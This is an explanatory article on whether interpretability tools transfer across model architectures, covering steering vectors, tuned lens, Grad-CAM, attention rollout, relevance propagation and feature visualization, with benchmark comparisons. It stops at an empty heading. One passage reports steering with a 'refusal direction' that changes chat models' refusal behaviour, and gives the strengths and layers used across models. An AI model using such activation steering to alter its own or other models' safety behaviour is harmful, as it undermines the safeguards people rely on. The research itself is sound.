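# Do interpretability tools transfer across architectures, or overfit to the models they were built on?

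## What would it mean for an interpretability tool to transfer, or to overfit?

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a trained neural network computes, or why it gave a particular output. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Nobody can identify a behaviour just by looking at those numbers. There are many kinds of interpretability tool. An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing an input. Researchers add a steering vector to those activations to change the network's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that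 rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each entry means.

Most of these tools were developed on a handful of networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts the modern history in 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2020, Olah and colleagues analysed the internals of another image classifier, InceptionV1. Researchers later turned to language models, and by mid-2024 they were running sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

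A tool's development models are the networks on which researchers designed, debugged and first demonstrated it. A new model is one that played no part in the design. Users mostly care about new models, which often differ from the development models in architecture, meaning the layout of computations, as well as in size, training data and weights.

### The architectures

A convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, slides the same small grids of weights (filters) across the whole picture. Each output value depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer below, often three by three. Pooling layers shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so a unit deep in the network responds to a large region of the image. Most layers roughly preserve the picture's layout, which makes it easy to trace an output back to a place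 in the picture.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the model uses the weights to add up the tokens' values. It runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

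Neither component overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its output to it, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Attn(h(ℓ − 1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has added its part. Unrolled, the formula makes the stream at any depth equal to the input embedding plus everything that earlier components have written. (It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.) A good deal of transformer interpretability depends on this sum. An analyst can split it into contributions from single heads, decode it halfway up the network, or add a steering vector as one more term.

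A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. It converts each patch to a vector with a learned linear map, adds information about the patch's position, and then processes the vectors as a text transformer processes tokens. It can combine information from any two patches in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners. Many versions also read the final classification from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

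Attention takes a lot of computation and memory on long texts, because the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the length and the keys and values of every earlier token must stay in memory. A recurrent language model instead keeps past text in a state of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, the state is a matrix S. At token t the model adds the outer product of that token's value and key, S(t) = S(t − 1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ, and reads the result out with the query, as S(t)q(t). *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes later variants that let old content decay, make the forgetting depend on the input, or correct what the state already holds. RWKV belongs to this family. Mamba has a similar fixed-size state, but its design comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*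 (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the drawback is that the model can no longer retrieve individual past tokens. Interpretability researchers also have no ready-made table of attention weights to inspect, and they have a new object to study, the state, which existing transformer tools were not designed for. Mamba and RWKV still have a residual stream running from layer to layer.

Hybrids mix the two, usually by using full attention in some layers and a recurrent mechanism in the rest. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the paper on one such model, puts the share of attention layers at 8% in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, 15% in Nemotron 3 Nano and 25% in Kimi Linear. Falcon-H1 instead places attention heads and recurrent heads inside the same layer.

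### Four things "transfer" can mean

The weakest claim of transfer is that a tool's procedure still works when everything is refitted on the new model. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* with the tuned lens, which trains a small linear map for each layer to turn the residual stream there into a prediction of the next token. On Mamba and RWKV, the predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers, and at every layer they were better than those of the logit lens, the older version without trained maps. The procedure therefore transferred, but the study did not try to reuse maps fitted on a transformer.

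A stronger claim is that a tool's published settings, such as the layer, strength or sparsity penalty, still work on other models. The evidence from steering is discouraging. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding enough of it makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. They looked for the smallest strength that made each model refuse at least half of these requests. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across the ten models where the direction worked, even after scaling to the typical size of each model's activations. Qwen2.5-72B also needed the direction added three quarters of the way up the network, while halfway was enough for the others. Someone who copied the 0.1 setting from Gemma-2-27B to Llama-3.1-70B would have seen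 the model answer most requests as usual, and might well have concluded that it has no refusal direction.

Researchers can also carry a fitted object from one model to another. Vectors from two models are not directly comparable, so this takes a learned map between their activations. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a linear map between the two sets of activations, and used it to carry the refusal direction across. The carried direction reproduced an average of 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction when the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, and 102% when the data also included harmful and harmless instructions. This kind of transfer depends on a correspondence between the two models, so it can fail even where rerunning the tool on each of them would succeed.

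Finally, "transfer" can refer to a finding about one model that turns out to hold in another. The usual example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next that time. Researchers have found such heads in transformers of many sizes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what "the same" head could even mean in two models, given that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two heads might match in function, in position, in when they appear during training, in their connections to other heads, or in where they sit in the space of weights. Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in Pythia, a suite of small open transformers, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes. The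 heads emerged at around step 1,000 of training in nearly every run, after about two billion tokens, but their positions agreed much less well. So even between near-identical models a finding can hold in one respect and fail in another. (The bolder idea that networks in general converge on the same features and circuits goes by the name of universality.)

These claims are easy to confuse, and confusing tools with findings is the most harmful mistake. If a model has no induction heads and a tool correctly finds none, the tool has transferred even though the earlier finding of induction heads has not.

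### Overfitting to a model

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it matches accidents of its training data. A model can also overfit to test data it was never trained on. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a study of a widely used image benchmark, describes the worry that researchers adapt their design choices to the test set and so implicitly fit the model to it. They keep the variants that score well on the test images and drop the rest, and after enough rounds, part of the surviving design's score is due to those particular images.

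Put a model in the place of the test set and the same thing can happen to an interpretability tool. Its designer tries a layer, a loss function, a baseline image or a way of normalising, looks at the result on GPT-2, and keeps what looks good. Some of those choices reflect how networks work in general. Others suit GPT-2. A tool is overfit to its development models to the extent that its designers kept choices because they worked there and the advantage does not carry over to other models. Its score on the development models is then optimistic, in that it overstates what a user should expect elsewhere. The natural measure is

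gap = average score on development models − average score on new models.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define a similar measure for the tuning of ordinary models. Their "meta-overfitting" is the test error of the chosen settings minus the validation error that led to the choice. They regard some gap as normal whenever data are finite. They worry more about a search that abandons good settings it had already found for ones that only looked better in validation. Likewise, an interpretability tool can show a gap and still be the best one available on new models.

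A gap does not establish overfitting either, and the best-known demonstration comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, then the field's main benchmark, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. A drop like this has three possible parts: adaptation to the old test set, which had been used for tuning for a decade, a difference between the old and new image distributions, and sampling error. Only the adaptation is overfitting. With 10,000 new images, sampling error was far too small to explain the drop. If adaptation were the main cause, later classifiers, which followed more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, they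 gained about 1.1 points on the new test for every point on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

For interpretability tools there are at least four other explanations to rule out.

A tool may fail to transfer because it rests on an assumption that is false of the new model. The logit lens decodes the residual stream with the matrix the model uses to produce its final output, assuming that intermediate layers hold a running prediction of the next token. In the Mamba models that Paulo and colleagues tested, the same matrix also encodes the input. The lens therefore returned the input token at the earliest layers, where its predictions were much worse than on RWKV, though they were similar in later layers. Using one matrix for both input and output is unrelated to recurrence (transformers can do it too), so someone who simply compared Mamba with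 the other models would have attributed the difference to the wrong cause. The line between a false assumption and overfitting is blurry, since a tool can overfit by relying on an assumption that nobody noticed and that happened to hold on the development model. But when the designers have stated the assumption, a user can check it before running the tool.

A tool may fail on a new model because its settings are wrong. The original steering recipe normalises the vectors, but Paulo and colleagues skipped this step because activation sizes differ so much between models that vectors of equal length had unequal effects. If they had normalised the vectors, they might have mistaken that mismatch for a property of recurrent networks. Retuning the tool on the new model rules out this explanation, provided researchers try a comparable number of settings on the original and new models before reporting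 the best.

The new model may lack the mechanism, or may organise it differently. *Olmo Hybrid* lists one recurrent model, xLSTM, with no attention layers, so a search for attention heads in it will find none. In hybrid models, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the softmax-attention layers look up information in the earlier text, but the linear-attention layers help build the query that determines what gets looked up. A tool that examines only attention heads, which is sensible on a pure transformer, would find the lookup but miss part of the process that directs it. The resulting gap is partly a fault of the tool and partly a result of how hybrids work.

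The metric may also mean something different on another model. Researchers often score the removal of the refusal direction by the drop in refusals on harmful prompts. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, ten of the eleven models refused between 64% and 95% of such prompts before the intervention. Mistral-7B refused only 9%, so no tool could have produced a large drop, and they left it out of their refusal averages. An evaluation that included it would have recorded a failure to transfer, even though the model had few refusals to remove.

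A single number is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Recht and colleagues could learn more because they had dozens of classifiers with different histories. A similar test is possible in principle for interpretability tools. If overfitting causes the gap, the tools tuned most heavily on one model should lose the most performance on others.

### Why it matters now

An interpretability tool that worked on only one general kind of transformer was acceptable while nearly every important language model was of that kind. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. They note that circuit analysis began in convolutional networks, but that the techniques that define the field today were developed around the transformer's residual stream, MLPs and attention. Recurrent models raise new questions, such as how to trace a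 cause through successive updates of a state. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, which is a problem for the many tools that use the next predicted token to tell what the model is doing. Mixture-of-experts layers cause difficulties even inside transformers. These layers send each token to a few of many small MLPs, so if an analyst changes an activation, later layers may pick different experts, and it becomes hard to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the rerouting. Barez and colleagues also report that researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses and knowledge editing to Mamba or RWKV, with varying success.

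Meanwhile, the models have changed. Tan and colleagues classified 58 publicly documented releases from 14 model families. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026 (up to late September). These counts somewhat overstate the change, because "hybrid" includes models that only alternate between local and global attention, and because the inventory is curated. Of the eleven high-performing open-weight models in their September 2026 snapshot, five interleave recurrent layers with attention, including Kimi K3 and three versions of Qwen3.8. Most of these five have about three recurrent layers for each attention layer. All eleven keep some way of looking up individual tokens, so a tool built for attention can still be applied to part of each model, but in the five with recurrent layers it usually covers only about a quarter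 of the layers.

The models that researchers use to develop interpretability tools are changing too. Pythia, which Trott used, has been a standard testbed for this kind of work since 2023. *Introducing Olmicro*, released on 30 November 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that publishes fully open models, presents Pythia's intended successor. The suite has models in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. All five are hybrids, in which 80% of the layers are recurrent and 20% use full attention. If researchers adopt the suite as widely as they did Pythia, they will develop the next generation of tools on hybrids and may then need to test whether those tools transfer to pure transformers.

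## Do heatmap explanations built for convolutional networks work on vision transformers?

Researchers designed most attribution maps for convolutional networks, then applied the same maps to vision transformers when those arrived around 2020. Two benchmarks have since scored these maps on both kinds of network. The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable from model to model in one benchmark but transferred only weakly in the other. Judging between these results requires some knowledge of how the maps work, starting with Grad-CAM, one of the most popular.

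### Grad-CAM and the pooling assumption

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a heatmap of the image regions that raise the score of one chosen class, such as "tiger cat". They start from the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called channels (14 by 14 positions each in VGG-16, one of their test networks). Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of channel k at row i and column j, and y for the class score before the final softmax. The first step is to compute the gradient of y with respect to each of these values, and to average the gradients over the Z positions of each grid:

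αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

This gives one weight per channel. The second step adds up the channels using these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

Stretching this small grid to the size of the image produces the heatmap.

The averaging step is where a particular architecture comes in. Suppose a network averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages to a linear classifier with weights wₖ, as the widely used ResNet-50 does. Then, apart from a constant,

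y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j),

and the gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z at every position. Averaging identical numbers loses nothing. Before the ReLU, the entries of the map add up exactly to y, so each entry is one position's share of the class score. Grad-CAM then draws the same picture as an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks of this kind.

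Without the pooling step, the gradients can differ from place to place. If a channel raises the class score in the top half of the image and lowers it equally in the bottom half, its average gradient is zero and it disappears from the map, however much it mattered. VGG-16 has fully connected layers where ResNet-50 has pooling, so the assumption of uniform gradients was already false on one of Grad-CAM's development models, but this did little harm. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, 56.5% of the boxes were wrong, compared with 57.2% for CAM on a version of VGG-16 rebuilt with pooling. Whether a false assumption breaks a tool therefore has to be tested.

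Some of Grad-CAM's other details came from trying variants on convolutional networks. Removing the ReLU raised the box error from 59.7% to 75.0% (on a simpler version of the test). Taking absolute values of the gradients lowered it slightly, to 58.2%, but the maps looked a bit worse, so the designers kept the signs. The maps also got worse in shallower layers. These decisions are reasonable, but making choices this way can overfit a tool to the models it was developed on.

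### What happens with a class token

A standard vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 has no grid of channels, but an analyst can easily make one from its 196 patch tokens. Each token is a vector of 768 numbers and comes from one patch in a 14 by 14 grid, so arranging the tokens in that grid gives 768 channels.

Another problem is that the classifier uses only the class token, which belongs to no patch. After the last block, the patch tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM would return a blank map. The usual remedy, also used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), is to compute the map at the input of the last transformer block, where the patch tokens can still affect the class token through attention. The softmax in attention makes each patch's influence depend on how well it and all the other patches match the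 class token's query. The gradients therefore vary across the grid, and the map no longer divides the class score exactly among the patches.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adapted Grad-CAM differently, by weighting the last attention map with its gradient. "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can therefore refer to two procedures that use different parts of the network.

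### Attention rollout

Other researchers built new tools around attention. A token's attention weights in a late layer are a poor guide to the input, because by then every token contains a mixture of many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back. In each layer they average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix W. The residual stream also carries each token forward unchanged, so they mix in the identity matrix I:

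A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I.

Multiplying these matrices across the layers sums over every path from an input token to a token in the final layer. For an image classifier, the heatmap is the class token's row of the product, arranged as a grid.

Rollout's quality varied widely in its first tests. Abnar and Zuidema developed it on a six-layer text transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. On that model, rollout scores had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the gradients of the input tokens. On an existing DistilBERT model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, the correlation was 0.13, only slightly better than the 0.09 for raw attention. The task also changed, so the drop may not be due to the model. They said the idea applies to any architecture that uses self-attention, but warned that it simplifies a great deal.

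Attention rollout leaves out parts of the model, such as the values and the MLPs, and so treats attention as importance. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that a token can receive high attention without mattering to the final class. Rollout also ignores which class the user asks about, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it produces the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

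### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers more of the network. It starts from the class score and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same in every layer. For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ xᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of output j and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

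Transformers contain operations that this rule doesn't suit. Chefer and colleagues found that it causes problems even in the additions of the residual stream. If one branch contributes 1,000 and the other −999, the output is 1 and the branches receive 1,000 and −999 times its relevance. These values add up to the right total but are too large to be useful individually. In matrix products, which attention uses twice, the general rule they started from doesn't even preserve the total. They rescaled the relevances to fix both problems, combined them with gradients, and multiplied the result across layers much as rollout does.

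*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a rule for each operation. Where attention multiplies two matrices, each receives half the relevance. The softmax is approximated linearly around its current input. Vision transformers also needed a noise-reducing rule in the linear layers because their maps, unlike those of language models, were visibly noisy, so the method changed slightly even between two kinds of transformer. *Revisiting LRP* points out that the existing rules also lose some relevance on standard transformers because they ignore the encoding of each token's position.

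### Why the attention tools stop at newer designs

Many later vision transformers don't use the plain design. Swin computes attention only inside small windows, which it shifts from layer to layer. It has no class token, and it merges patches between stages, so the final layers work on a 7 by 7 grid. Rollout needs a matrix that links every token to every other, and a class-token row to read at the end. Swin has neither, and its matrices can't be multiplied together directly because the number of tokens changes between stages. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) omits rollout for a small Swin model. Nishankar and colleagues left both rollout and AttnLRP undefined on six of their seven transformers.

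When relevance propagation is "undefined" for a model, it is mostly because nobody has written the rules. According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), the AttnLRP software supports a few language model families (including Llama, Qwen and BERT) and standard vision transformers, each through a custom copy of the model. Attention inside a Swin window still consists of two matrix products and a softmax, so the published rules should apply there once someone has programmed them. Lee and Millan Arias avoid this model-by-model work by attaching rules to the elementary operations from which all networks are built, such as additions and products. Their 47 rules covered 99.9% of the operations in 15 models, including the recurrent model Mamba, for which *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) had derived dedicated rules. This coverage means only that the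 program runs. They checked the quality of the maps on four models, each either a standard transformer or VGG-16.

Linear attention raises a deeper difficulty, because the relevances depend on the order in which a program multiplies the matrices. Without the softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, and a program can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first without changing the output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the half-and-half rule gives 12 to the factor 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the factor 2 gets the 12. Yet setting any one of the three to zero would change the output by the same 24. The paper also reports that the two orders gave different attributions in small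 linear-attention networks trained on handwritten digits. A rule for linear attention is therefore easy to write down, but its heatmap will depend partly on a programmer's choice that has no effect on what the model does.

### A first benchmark finds stable rankings

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) tests whether heatmaps reflect what the model uses. The researchers divided each image into 16 squares, blanked one square at a time, and recorded how far the target class's score fell. They added up the heatmap's values inside each square and computed the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops. The in-domain single-deletion score is this correlation averaged over all images. A score of 1 means that the heatmap always ranks the squares in the same order as the drops, and 0 means that it ranks them no better than chance.

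An ordinary classifier isn't trained on images with blank squares, so blanking a square might lower its score because the image looks strange rather than because information is missing. To make such images "in-domain", Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned every model on images, half of which had one random square blanked. Accuracy hardly changed, except on one unusual network, where it rose by four points.

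The score can also be compared between models, unlike results from the more common incremental-deletion test. That test removes more and more of the image and tracks the model's output, so a more confident model can get a different result even when its heatmaps are equally good. The score is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the squares, which stretching or compressing a model's outputs does not change.

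The study counts 23 methods, two of which are networks designed to be explainable. On ResNet-50, the best of the other 21 was Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline, which scored 0.255. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM scored 0.236, and saliency, the plain gradient of the class score, scored 0.127. All of these scores are low, whereas BagNet-33, one of the two explainable networks, scored 0.797.

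Heatmap quality varied strongly with the model. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lowest on ViT-B/16. Scores also fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and were mostly lower in wider versions of ResNet-50. Some of the drop on ViT-B/16 may therefore have the same cause as the drop in larger convolutional networks, and have little to do with attention.

The ranking of methods, however, stayed "fairly stable" across the three architectures. Hesse and colleagues show this in a plot but give no correlation. Eleven of the 23 methods are variants of two, Integrated Gradients and the simpler input-times-gradient, and related methods may keep their order more easily than unrelated ones. Grad-CAM and a near-identical variant tended to rank first on the models with the most accurate heatmaps, and Integrated Gradients on those with less accurate heatmaps. On ViT-B/16,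 Integrated Gradients shared first place with the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, while rollout ranked in the middle.

### A second benchmark finds that they transfer poorly

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested many more designs, running 13 heatmap methods on 1,000 images and eight pretrained networks: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, and six later models that mix information across the image in other ways. One of their two measures of localisation was the pointing game, which counts a hit when the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside a box around the object. They kept it for comparison with earlier work. They ranked the methods by this score on each network and correlated the rankings, so that 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48.

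The most striking failure was Grad-CAM's on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. Its pointing score was 0.98 on ResNet-50 but only 0.55 on the larger of two EfficientViT models, below the score of about 0.61 that random points get because the objects are large and usually central. Since random points score so high and some scores are perfect, the pointing game is an easy test. Nishankar and colleagues therefore put more trust in their other measure, the share of a heatmap's total heat that falls within the object's exact outline, where a random map gets 0.18. But they computed it for only six of the 13 methods, and the correlation of 0.35 comes from the pointing game. The table gives both scores for Grad-CAM, and the outline score for VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

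| Network | How it mixes information across the image | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within shifted windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a shrunken copy of the image | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and over a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
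| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The heatmaps with perfect pointing scores get only 0.51 to 0.60 on the other measure, so nearly half of their heat falls outside the object. VarGrad matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The two measures do agree about EfficientViT.

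Grad-CAM++, a close relative of Grad-CAM, failed on ViT-B/16. Its pointing score fell to 0.49, from 0.97 on ResNet-50, and tiny changes to the image altered its map about 90 times as much. Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight, a fraction with higher derivatives of the class score in the numerator and denominator. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when all patches interact through one softmax, terms of opposite sign can cancel in the denominator, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies noise. Grad-CAM avoids this division because it only averages gradients. The explanation fits most of the networks they tested, but it fits PVT-v2 less well. Every position in PVT-v2 can also draw on a downsampled version of the whole image, yet Grad-CAM++ was stable there.

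The attention tools were tested only on ViT-B/16 and did not stand out. In the pointing game, AttnLRP scored 0.83, below Grad-CAM, and Rollout scored 0.64, barely above random points. Rollout was the most stable method on that network, but its maps were nearly flat and so had little room to change.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness, which is closer to what Hesse and colleagues wanted to measure. Their first metric, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in the model's output with the heat assigned to those pixels. Its averages all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). A second metric separated the methods somewhat better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. The 2026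 benchmark therefore has no clear faithfulness result to compare with the 2024 deletion scores.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The correlation of 0.35 is an average over 28 pairs of networks. Calculated from the published pointing scores, the mean correlation is 0.63 among the six networks without linear attention, but −0.02 between those six and the two EfficientViT models, which use it. The two EfficientViT models have a correlation of 0.67 with each other. Most of the failure to transfer is therefore between the EfficientViT models and the other six networks, and Hesse and colleagues did not test any EfficientViT models.

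Even at that boundary, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for most of the disagreement. Without them, the correlation between the EfficientViT models and the other six rises from −0.02 to 0.53. The pointing rankings for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which appear in both studies, correlate at 0.48, or at 0.73 without Grad-CAM++. Dropping methods after seeing them fail proves nothing about methods in general, and many of the ResNet-50 scores are so close that small errors could reorder them. But these numbers suggest that the two benchmarks disagree less than their summaries do. The other methods keep their order moderately well, while the CAM methods fail on particular designs.

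Changing the metric can reorder the methods as much as changing the network. Hesse and colleagues also ran incremental deletion on the same ResNet-50. The version of Integrated Gradients that ranked first of 19 methods by their own metric ranked 15th by incremental deletion. Across all 19 methods, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.37, even though both metrics work by deleting parts of the image. The pointing game differs from these two metrics more than they differ from each other.

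The studies also prepared their heatmaps differently. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values before scoring, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it. Hesse and colleagues found that doing this lowered the score of the best version of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125. Grad-CAM's maps have no negative values, so taking absolute values doesn't change them. The 2026 protocol may therefore have put methods that use signs, including AttnLRP, at a disadvantage.

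A more basic objection to localisation tests is that they can penalise a correct heatmap. If a classifier recognises a boat by the water around it, a correct heatmap will highlight the water and lose points. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, because the training images had a gender bias. After they balanced the images and retrained the network, the maps highlighted things like white coats and stethoscopes. A test that rewarded highlighting the stethoscope would have marked the first maps as wrong, even though they had exposed the bias. Localisation tests can also reward a method that ignores what the network has learned, since merely outlining prominent objects would score well in the pointing game. Some researchers therefore repeat such tests on networks with random weights.

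Deletion tests can also make a correct heatmap look wrong. If two squares contain the same evidence, blanking either one may barely change the model's output, even though the heatmap is right to highlight both. Because each image is divided into 16 squares, the single-deletion score also can't assess detail finer than a square.

Grad-CAM's low score on EfficientViT probably reflects a faulty heatmap rather than a model that relies on the background. Occlusion, one of the benchmark's 13 methods, slides a blank patch over the image and records how far the class score drops, which is a direct but crude measure of what the model uses. Occlusion's hottest point fell inside the object's box on 96% of images for the smaller EfficientViT and 88% for the larger, so these models do use the object and Grad-CAM misses it. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 and occlusion 0.66, so the pointing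 game may overstate Grad-CAM's accuracy on that model.

It is less certain why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. Like Swin, the model ends in a 7 by 7 spatial grid, so it isn't missing a feature map. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so evenly over the grid that the heatmap's peak lands in the wrong place. Consistent with this, the activations in EfficientViT's last layer were about half as uneven as Swin's in 20 images. But ViT-B/16 also connects every patch to every other, and Grad-CAM works well there. The benchmark also didn't match the networks for size, which ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters. Size alone can't be the reason, since the larger EfficientViT has about as many parameters as ResNet-50, but the design can't separate the effect of linear attention from that of the two models' other differences. The benchmark also used only one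 random seed and applied Grad-CAM at each network's customary layer without searching for a better one. A much cleaner test would compare EfficientViT with a version that uses softmax attention but is otherwise trained the same way.

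## Do synthetic images of what a neuron detects work beyond early convolutional networks?

An attribution map shows where in an image the evidence for a class lies, but not what that evidence is. To find out what a unit of the network detects, feature visualization generates an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The unit can be a single neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer or the score of a class. If the image for a channel is covered in fur, the channel probably responds to fur.

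Researchers refined the method mostly on one convolutional network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the standard procedure failed on deeper networks and vision transformers. Later versions produce readable images for these networks, but the most readable images rely heavily on real photographs, which makes it harder to tell how much of an image comes from the network.

### The recipe developed on GoogLeNet

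The network's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Starting from random noise, a program computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation a(x), nudges the image x in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints this produces a fine-grained pattern that excites the unit but looks like static to a person. The usual remedy is a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images:

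x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses noise, but it suppresses genuine edges as well.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, changed the way the program stores the image instead. A Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and high-frequency waves carry fine detail, and natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. The program adjusts a list of wave coefficients z, multiplies them by fixed weights w that boost the low frequencies, and converts the result back into pixels:

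x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each step then changes broad shapes more than fine detail. High frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing towards them.

The recipe also transforms the image at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can grow. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. They judged the results by eye on GoogLeNet and noted that the hyperparameters make it hard to compare variants fairly. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later described the method's design choices and settings as mostly optimized for that single network. Developing a method this way makes overfitting to that network likely.

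### Failure on deeper networks

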